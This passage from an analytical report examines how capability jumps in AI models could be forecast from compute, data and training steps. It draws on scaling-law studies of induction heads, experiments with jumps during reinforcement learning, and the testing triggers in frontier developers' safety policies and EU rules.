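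A training run is a path through this space. The developer chooses the model's size and the settings, then trains until the path crosses the surface. In each step, the model reads *B* passages (the batch size) of *C* tokens each (the context size), so it reads *U* × *B* × *C* tokens in *U* steps. For a model with *N* parameters, this training takes about 6 × *N* × *U* × *B* × *C* operations. When *N*, *B* and *C* are fixed, the number of steps determines the numbers of tokens and operations, and vice versa. A model with a different size or batch size follows a different path and may cross the surface somewhere else.

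*From Approximation to Emergence* describes such a surface with a simple condition. A model falls short of an ideal one because of three errors, which come from incomplete training, too few parameters and too little data. It has the ability if these errors add up to less than the margin by which the ideal model would succeed. For example, if the margin is 0.30 and the errors are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, they total 0.35 and the model fails, but longer training could bring the total below 0.30. If the error from too little data alone were 0.32, neither more training steps nor more parameters would give it the ability. The condition is only schematic, and using it for a real ability would require a way to measure all three errors.

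### When induction heads form

Induction heads are the best-measured example in language models. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) looked for a formula that would predict, before training starts, when these heads will form. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, using many batch and context sizes, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

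To detect induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence repeated twice. They measured how strongly its best head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. This score stays low, rises abruptly and then levels off, and they took the start of the rise as the moment of formation. The number of steps up to that point follows

steps = *T*/(*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62),

where *T* is e^13.26, or about 574,000. Each step uses *B* × *C* tokens, so

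tokens = *T* × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38.

For a context size of 1,024, the law gives the following thresholds:

| Parameters | Batch size | Steps | Tokens | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 16 | 2,800 | 46 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 50 million | 512 | 780 | 407 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 7 billion | 16 | 2,800 | 46 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 7 billion | 512 | 780 | 407 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |

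With the larger batch, each step uses 32 times as much text but advances training only as far as about 3.6 steps with the smaller batch. Induction heads therefore form after fewer steps but about nine times as many tokens, so whether they form earlier or later depends on which is counted. This may partly explain why earlier studies reported that they form anywhere between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training.

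Model size had no significant effect on the number of steps or tokens before the heads formed. Since compute is proportional to model size, the threshold in compute is about 140 times higher for a 7-billion-parameter model than for a 50-million one. Someone who took the 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations measured in the smallest run as the threshold would wrongly predict that the heads in the 7-billion-parameter model form before the first step is complete, since a single step with a batch size of 512 takes 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations.

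### How well the law fits

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 35 models, with 50 million to 7 billion parameters and about 500 to 2 million tokens per step. The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the law's accuracy, because both counts include the known number of tokens per step, which varies widely between runs. In a stricter test, the researchers repeatedly fitted the law to 28 models and predicted the number of steps for the other seven. The predictions explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation.

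They also trained some configurations with three random seeds. Their published averages, which appear to be base-10 logarithms of the number of steps, allow a direct comparison:

| Batch size | Context size | Steps from the law | Steps measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
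| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The law is usually within about a third of the measured value, which is a good result for a formula with three fitted numbers. But it overestimates the effect of increasing the batch size when batches are already large. Between batch sizes of 128 and 512, the measured number of steps falls by only 16 per cent, while the law predicts 40 per cent. Aoyama and colleagues also observe that the step at which formation occurs hardly changes beyond a batch size of 128. They suspect that adding more text to a batch eventually stops making each update more accurate. Beyond that point, a larger batch would leave the threshold in steps unchanged and raise the threshold in tokens almost in proportion.

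The finding that model size has no effect is also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the size exponent runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a model 140 times as large might need anywhere from about half as many steps to nearly twice as many. All the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models, trained with the same batch and context sizes, so the table's figures for a 7-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 16 are an extrapolation.

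The timing of the jump also depends on which event is measured. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate law to the accuracy with which models copy a repeated sequence. Under this law, with a context size of 1,024, accuracy starts to improve at about 9,200 steps for a batch size of 16 and 1,200 steps for a batch size of 512. With the small batch, this is more than three times as many steps as the heads take to form, but with the large batch it is only one and a half times as many. The two events therefore have different surfaces, even though accurate copying depends on the heads.

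### Text that more steps cannot replace

Every step in these runs used new text, so the token count alone cannot show whether a model needed more data or more updates. Comparing batch sizes helps to separate the two. With a batch size of 16, about 46 million tokens were enough for induction heads to form. A model with a batch size of 512 reads that much text in its first 87 steps, but according to the law its induction heads form almost 700 steps later. By step 87 it had probably seen enough text and needed more updates.

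Below a true data threshold, repeating training steps on the same examples can't make up for the missing ones. Repetition gives a model more chances to use the information in those examples but adds no new information. Montanari and Wang's neuron, for instance, never found the hidden direction with five examples per dimension.

The content of the text can matter as much as the amount. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real English and varied two properties. Frequency was the share of tokens that had already occurred in the same passage. Reliability was how often such a token was followed by the same token as before. The boundary for the formation of induction heads was roughly

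reliability = 0.156/frequency^0.378.

When 1 per cent of tokens are repeats, induction heads form only if the continuation matches at least about 89 per cent of the time. When 90 per cent are repeats, a match rate of about 16 per cent is enough. At a match rate of 10 per cent, no induction heads formed at any repeat frequency tested.

The total number of repeated pairs does not by itself determine whether induction heads form. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 has the same share of repeated pairs, 3 per cent, as text with the two values swapped, but induction heads formed only in the first case. A model also needs passages long enough to contain repeats. With real text and context sizes of 16 or less, the heads did not form within a billion tokens. Longer training might conceivably have changed some of these results, but a forecaster who counted only tokens would have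 expected heads in all these models.

### What a step or an operation is worth

A threshold in steps applies to a particular batch size and learning rate. A lower learning rate generally means more steps, because each update moves the weights less. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate in all their own runs, so their constant *T* cannot show how the threshold depends on the rate. In Howe's small models, halving the rate more than doubled the gap between precursor and jump.

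A compute threshold holds only for a fixed split of operations between model size and data, and it can also be specific to one network design. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes an experiment on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly change according to a simple rule. Transformers had to predict the row after many updates. With little compute, a network that predicted the final row directly did better than a looped one, which can work through the updates in order. Above a certain amount of compute, the looped network suddenly did better, probably because it had enough compute to simulate every update. A developer could not have used this threshold to predict when the other design would improve.

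### An ability expected at 3 × 10²⁶ operations

Suppose someone tells a laboratory that a dangerous ability appears at 3 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and nothing else. The figure comes from a model with 1 trillion parameters that had read 50 trillion tokens, but the laboratory doesn't know this. It is deciding whether to train a model of half that size, the same size or twice the size. The point at which each would acquire the ability depends on what the ability requires:

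| Requirement | 0.5 trillion parameters | 1 trillion parameters | 2 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| A certain loss | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 50 trillion tokens and at least 1 trillion parameters | Never | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |

In the first row, which resembles the law for induction heads, the smaller model becomes dangerous at half the compute the laboratory was told to watch for. Safety tests planned for 3 × 10²⁶ operations would come far too late. In the last row, the smaller model never becomes dangerous, much as networks with a single attention head never learned to add longer numbers in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

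The second row assumes that the removable loss has two equal parts in the original model, one falling as 1/*N*^0.3 and the other as 1/*D*^0.3, where *D* is the number of tokens. A larger model can then make up for less training text, and vice versa, so the threshold moves by no more than about 20 per cent. Compute is therefore a fairly good guide if the ability depends only on loss and developers divide their compute in similar ways. Work on loss thresholds by Du, Zeng and colleagues suggests that some abilities do depend only on loss, at least among models trained on the same data.

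Even with the right model size, the ability might not appear at the stated compute. If it followed the same law as induction heads, doubling the batch size would multiply the number of tokens needed by 2^0.63, or about 1.55. This would raise the threshold from 3 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations with no change to the model or the source of its text. The laboratory might also have only 10 trillion tokens of suitable text and use each one five times. It would then reach the stated compute, but the ability would not appear if it required 50 trillion different tokens.

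### Jumps during reinforcement learning

The figure may also leave out the compute that developers spend after a model's initial training, for example on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training increases the likelihood of the kinds of attempts that earn a reward. For mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic check of the final answer.

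Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced a capability jump using puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions, so neither could have appeared in a language model's training data. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed even with 128 attempts per puzzle.

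Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because the model never succeeded and so received no reward to learn from. Giving partial credit for each test a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but the model still almost never solved a whole puzzle. The researchers then used partial credit as a warm-up and switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

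This jump took little compute compared with pretraining. Each step used 768 attempts, so the 450 steps of the long flat stretch used about 350,000. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. If each attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, those steps would have used about 10²⁰ operations. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which takes almost 10²⁴ operations for a model of this size. The model would therefore have gone from almost complete failure to near-perfect success while its total training compute rose by about 0.01 per cent.

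The number of steps, like the amount of compute, did not by itself determine when the jump came. When the researchers saved successful attempts and reused them in training, the jump came earlier, but the rise afterwards was slower. Showing the model which tests it had failed also brought the jump forward, but made training less stable. In another experiment, they replaced the warm-up with easier puzzles. Practice on puzzles that involved recognising patterns, as the target puzzles did, led to near-complete mastery of the target. After practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that involved comparing numbers, the model hardly improved on the target. A forecaster who knew only the model, the number of steps and the difficulty of the practice puzzles could not have predicted which run would succeed.

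The model may have had a slight ability before the jump. A model that fails 128 times may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts, which at 768 attempts per step would produce a success about every 13 steps. The flat stretch may partly be the time needed to collect and reinforce these rare successes. If so, the number of attempts per step is another dimension of the surface.

### Why the mix of tasks matters

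Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory of these plateaus. They study a simplified transformer that already knows how to carry out each step of a task and has to learn which step comes next. It gets a reward only if the final answer is right. For a task of *L* steps, the learning signal is roughly proportional to

Δ^*L* × (1 − Δ),

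where Δ is close to the model's reliability on each step. When Δ is small, long tasks give almost no signal. At a value of 0.8, the signal from a 5-step task is about 7,500 times as strong as the signal from a 45-step task. At 0.95, it is only about eight times as strong.

Short tasks can therefore make a model reliable enough to start learning from longer ones. But as the model masters the short tasks, the factor 1 − Δ shrinks and their signal fades. If the next tasks are only a little longer, they start providing a signal before this happens, and progress is steady. If they are much longer, the model goes through a plateau, improving very slowly on the little signal that remains, before performance on the long tasks jumps. In the theory, the number of steps in this plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the rate roughly doubles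 the plateau's length.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea by training existing language models to multiply. They gave a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters pairs of numbers with the same number of digits. Its accuracy passed 90 per cent within 100 training steps on three- and four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for 1,000 steps on five-digit numbers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters learned to multiply five- and six-digit numbers, but it belongs to a newer generation, so its size may not be the reason.

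The mix of training problems also mattered. When the smaller model trained on every length from three to nine digits, it learned the longer problems one after another. When it trained on only three, six and nine digits, it plateaued for a long time before learning the next length, and its accuracy on the longest problems stayed at zero throughout. The theory covers tasks that differ only in length, whereas writing an exploit may require knowledge that no easier task provides. Still, the multiplication results show that a developer could make a jump happen earlier just by adding training problems of intermediate difficulty.

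More reinforcement learning does not always bring a jump. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, Sun and colleagues found that the warm-up raised partial credit a little, but complete solutions never appeared. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes training problems on which a model regularly earns rewards but still does not improve. So rare success is not the only obstacle, and a flat curve during reinforcement learning may or may not eventually be followed by a jump.

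### Compute spent on each answer

A model also uses compute after training, whenever it works on a task. For the laboratory's 1-trillion-parameter model, processing the 100 million tokens that AISI allows per simulated cyberattack would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a millionth of its training compute. Yet the token budget for each task can determine whether a model succeeds, as the reruns by Lyptus Research suggested.

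Suppose the laboratory stops training its half-trillion-parameter model early, and the model succeeds at a dangerous task in only 2 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and a program can recognise a success, 100 attempts give an 87 per cent chance of at least one. At 100 million tokens each, they would take about 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the training compute. Whoever uses the model chooses how much compute to use on attempts, possibly long after the laboratory has recorded the model as below the threshold.

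To use the original figure, the laboratory would need to know the first model's size, how much distinct text it was trained on, and its batch size and learning rate. It would also need to know the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning and the budget the testers allowed for each task. If its own plans matched on all these points, it could use 3 × 10²⁶ operations as a threshold and convert it into tokens or steps. For each difference, it would need a measured rule for how the threshold moves, like the exponents for batch and context size in the law for induction heads. The laboratory could measure such rules on small models, but it would be assuming that the surface keeps the same shape at a much larger scale.

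## How much warning time each measure gives

The argument's fourth premise is that forecasters know the future path of the control parameter. Without that knowledge, a laboratory that knows a threshold in the right unit still can't predict when its models will reach it. Compute, data and training steps grow in different ways, and developers learn their future values at different times, so the same jump can come with years of warning or a few days, depending on which one the threshold is measured in.

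### Compute that multiplies every year

The compute in the largest training runs has grown by a roughly constant factor each year. If the largest run today uses *C* operations and this amount multiplies by *g* every year, it will be *C* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. Setting this equal to the threshold *C** and solving for *t* gives the warning time in years,

*W* = ln(*C**/*C*)/ln(*g*).

With *g* = 4, a threshold four times away gives one year of warning, and a threshold sixteen times away gives two.

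Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6. There are two reasons to expect slower growth. First, part of the increase came from longer training runs, whose duration has grown by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year. Second, the leading laboratories have expanded faster than the world's total supply of AI chips. Epoch AI points out that they can't do so for ever, and that their growth would then depend more directly on chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5 times a year.

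| Yearly growth in compute | Where the figure comes from | Time to double | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Chip sales | 9 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 3.6 | Recent trend without longer runs | 7 months | 13 months | 22 months |
| 4 | Low end of the confidence interval | 6 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 5 | Trend since 2020 | 5 months | 10 months | 17 months |
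| 6 | High end of the confidence interval | 5 months | 9 months | 15 months |

The last column also gives the effect of a tenfold error in *C**. At *g* = 4, such an error moves the date by about 1.7 years, however far away the threshold is. If a forecaster thinks a threshold is four times away but the true value is ten times lower, the largest model is already past it and there is no warning. Uncertainty about *g* matters much less for a threshold this close, since varying *g* across its whole confidence interval moves the date by only three months.

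An error in *C* changes the estimated warning time just as much, and outsiders often don't know *C*. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the trend continued from there, the largest run by December 2026 would be nearly ten times as big. An outsider who can't tell which figure is closer to the truth can't predict the date of a jump to within a year and a half.

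Forecasters have better information about how much compute will be available, because large data centres are hard to hide and take a long time to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to construct. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations in nine months. On the same assumptions, Meta's Hyperion site, with a planned capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁸. Neither site could reach a threshold of 10²⁹ operations in that time, which gives more than a year of fairly reliable warning. A developer could still reach it sooner by spreading one run over several sites.

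### One run can cross the whole gap

The formula assumes that compute grows smoothly, but a developer's largest model stays the same size until the next large run. If a developer's last large run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and each year's run uses five times as much as the one before, the next will use 2.5 × 10²⁷. The formula gives a warning time of six weeks for a threshold of 6 × 10²⁶ operations and almost a year for a threshold of 2.4 × 10²⁷. The same run crosses both thresholds, so the developer has no finished model between them to test.

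Because of these steps, mistaking one of those two thresholds for the other would not change which model has the ability. But if the true threshold were 2.6 × 10²⁷, just above the size of the next run, the jump would not come until the run after that, a year later.

The developer could test copies of the model saved during the run. The copy trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations would come about a quarter of the way through, and the one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁷ almost at the end. Each copy has more parameters and less training text than a finished model trained with the same compute, so it may cross the threshold at a different point.

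Anthropic's models have improved in uneven steps. On the company's own capability index, its best models gained about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, equivalent to five months of extra progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it. A forecast based on the trend would have been late for Mythos Preview but roughly right for Opus 4.7.

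### Better methods bring the threshold closer

A threshold in compute assumes that developers keep using the same methods. Better algorithms let them reach the same performance with less compute, so *C** falls while *C* rises. Researchers often combine the two effects in a quantity called effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the progress between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms. If better methods divide the compute needed by *a* each year, the warning time becomes

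*W* = ln(*C**/*C*)/(ln *g* + ln *a*),

where *C** is the threshold under today's methods.

An illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses *g* = 3 and *a* = 3, so effective compute grows ninefold in a year. Growth in compute alone would close a tenfold gap in 25 months, and better algorithms shorten that to under 13. Under the policy's definition, doubling the speed of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Effective compute then grows 81-fold in a year, and a tenfold gap closes in just over six months.

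If compute still grows only threefold a year, algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar speed-up of about 2.5 to 3 times and estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve it. In Cotra's simple model, labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and the speed of algorithmic progress grows as the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Cotra calls this very uncertain, though it is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

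The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

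The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Suppose a threshold would be 12 months away at the old pace:

| Speed relative to the old pace | Remaining warning |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 months |
| 1.4 | 9 months |
| 2 | 6 months |
| 2.9 | 4 months |

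Outsiders cannot narrow this range themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

The pace may also keep rising. Suppose a threshold is two years away at the old pace and progress is now twice as fast. If the speed stays there, the warning time is one year. If the speed keeps rising and doubles every six months, the warning time is about seven and a half months. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but this does not show that the speed will double every six months.

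A new training method can also suddenly bring a threshold closer. Epoch AI found that when developers introduced reasoning models, performance on three of four measures made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. If a threshold needs ten times the current compute and *g* = 5, the warning time is 17 months. A new method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of five would leave a twofold gap and immediately reduce the warning time to five months, but a forecaster who tracked only pretraining compute would see no change.

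### Text that the developer chooses in advance

A data threshold can give warning before a run begins, because the developer knows what text it plans to use. Suppose experiments have shown that an ability appears once a model has trained on 10 billion tokens of a particular kind, such as worked examples of exploits. A developer plans a 100-day run on 20 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them of this kind. The model will train on 200 million relevant tokens a day and reach the threshold on day 50. If the developer fixes the data mixture two months before the run, it has about 110 days of warning.

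The laboratory can also use that time to change the outcome. If it cuts the share of relevant tokens to 0.04 per cent, the model will train on only 8 billion of them, and the ability will not appear. Outsiders rarely know what a training mixture contains, so they get this warning only if the laboratory shares its plans.

Within a run, an error in the estimated threshold throws off the predicted date by the same factor. The jump would come on day 25 if the true threshold were 5 billion tokens, and on the last day if it were 20 billion. With a fourfold error, which is easy to make for features like those in Nguyen and Barbier's networks, the jump could come on day 12 or not during the run at all.

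Changing the data mixture during training can also remove the warning. Developers often raise the share of code and other high-quality text towards the end of training. Suppose the laboratory begins with the safe share of 0.04 per cent, then raises it to 0.2 per cent on day 70. The model has read 5.6 billion relevant tokens by then, and at the new rate of 400 million a day it reaches 10 billion on day 81. The original plan implied that the jump would never happen, so the laboratory has only the 11 days after the change as warning.

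All of this assumes that the laboratory can recognise the relevant text. A filter for exploits would miss a general programming manual that might teach much of the same skill. Relevant examples are even harder to count in reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own attempts during training and nobody knows beforehand how many will succeed.

### Ten days within a training run

A precursor can give warning without a threshold known beforehand, but only once the run is under way. In the small models that Howe trained, the precursor appeared after about 84% of the time to the jump had passed. If a frontier model followed the same pattern, trained at a steady speed and jumped on day 60, the precursor would appear around day 50, leaving a little under ten days of warning.

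On day 50, the laboratory would know only that the jump due on day 60 would come between day 56 and day 69, because Howe's predicted range is 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the sign appears. The warning time is also proportional to how late the jump comes, so the laboratory would have about 32 days' warning of a jump on day 200 and 19 hours' warning of a jump on day 5.

The laboratory needs part of this time to find the sign and decide what to do. Suppose it examines a saved copy every three days, so the sign may be up to three days old when anyone sees it. Ruling out a false alarm takes two more days, and managers take another three to decide. At worst, 1.6 of the original 9.6 days are left, and a jump on day 56 would come before the decision.

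A developer can avoid this by deciding before the run what it will do if the sign appears. The rule is stated in training steps rather than days, so pausing the run postpones the jump in that model for as long as the pause lasts. Ten days is then enough if someone is willing to stop an expensive run on evidence that may be misleading. Pausing does not delay a jump in a competitor's model.

Tests can take much longer to prepare than to run. Preparing the biological-attack trials that followed GPT-4 took almost a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, anyone starting such a test from scratch would need to foresee a threshold at least five times ahead in compute. In the finetuning experiments by Snell and colleagues, the furthest successful forecasts reached only 1.9 to 4.3 times ahead, or 5 to 11 months at that growth rate.

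### When developers have to test

Safety policies determine whether anyone is monitoring for a capability jump when it happens. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, and that most of these efforts remain voluntary. The policies have also influenced legislation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

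Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes nearly eight months. At 81-fold growth, it takes less than four. Anthropic had lengthened the post-training interval from three months because frequent testing was making the tests less thorough.

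Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also included a sixfold buffer in scale between a current model and a dangerous capability. Knowing that a model is at least that far from a threshold requires a forecast. In a 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, without a jump, but wrote that "in the future, quantitative predictions may become necessary". The 2024 policy replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance.

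Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, still current in December 2026, relies mainly on scheduled reports and on judgement. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, it would increase between three- and ninefold from one report to the next. A model's capabilities could jump during training, and the model could be in internal use for weeks before the public learned of the jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

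One threshold in the policy, for the automation of AI research, does allow for forecasts. It applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI. On 10 November 2026 the company announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in its description of Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both judgements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

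Even so, the announcement may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. If they had, almost four months passed before the company said so. Part of the difficulty was the threshold's definition, which Anthropic revised in April and again in July, and which it says has been hard to put into practice.

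Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have capabilities that create systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. Grok 4 used about fifty times the threshold. The threshold determines which models get closer attention and is not meant to predict how much compute a particular ability requires.

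The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which providers can sign to show that they comply, requires signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the compute a model uses when it answers. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones and explain their assumptions, but the estimate can be a wide range of dates.

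In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to run tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and to forecast risks early enough to leave time for safeguards. The April 2025 version ties testing mainly to planned releases, major new agents and unexpectedly large gains. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in finetuning. The 2025 versions replace these intervals with regular testing, but keep the idea of an alert threshold, a test score indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

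| Policy | What triggers tests or reports | Forecast | A jump it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The calendar, and judgements that a model is more capable or riskier | Expected progress counts towards the AI research threshold | One during training or early internal use |
| OpenAI, 2025 version | Mainly planned releases and unexpectedly large gains | Explicit in the 2023 version | One in a model that OpenAI has no plan to release |
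| Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | Regular testing, with alert thresholds | Implied, since an alert should come before the danger | One that follows a flat score |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations of training compute | Notice when a provider knows it will pass the figure | One below that figure, or one from compute used after training |
| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points that the signatory chooses | Estimated dates for higher risk tiers | One between two trigger points |

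An alert threshold works well if scores rise gradually, because the developer can set it far enough below the dangerous level to give warning. Before a jump, the score may stay at the level of guessing until it is too late for a warning. Shorter intervals between tests reduce the delay in noticing a jump but don't predict it. None of these policies bases its intervals on a measured critical point.

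Warning also has to lead to action. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Under the current version, it promises to delay development in narrower circumstances, such as when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The company argues that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Compute thresholds are therefore the most useful to governments, because they allow time to agree on rules for all developers, while the shorter warnings mostly help the laboratory training the model.

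| Measure | Typical warning | Main source of error | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Months to years before the run | The threshold may be wrong by a large factor, or better methods may lower it. A tenfold error moves the date by 17 months at fivefold yearly growth. | Prepare tests and defences, agree on rules between developers, or limit the size of the run |
| Data | Weeks to months, starting when the developer settles the mixture | The developer may misjudge which text matters, or change the mixture during the run | Remove or postpone the relevant text |
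| Training steps | Hours to weeks, starting when the precursor appears | The sign may be false or missing, and its timing may differ in large models | Pause the run, test saved copies and restrict access |
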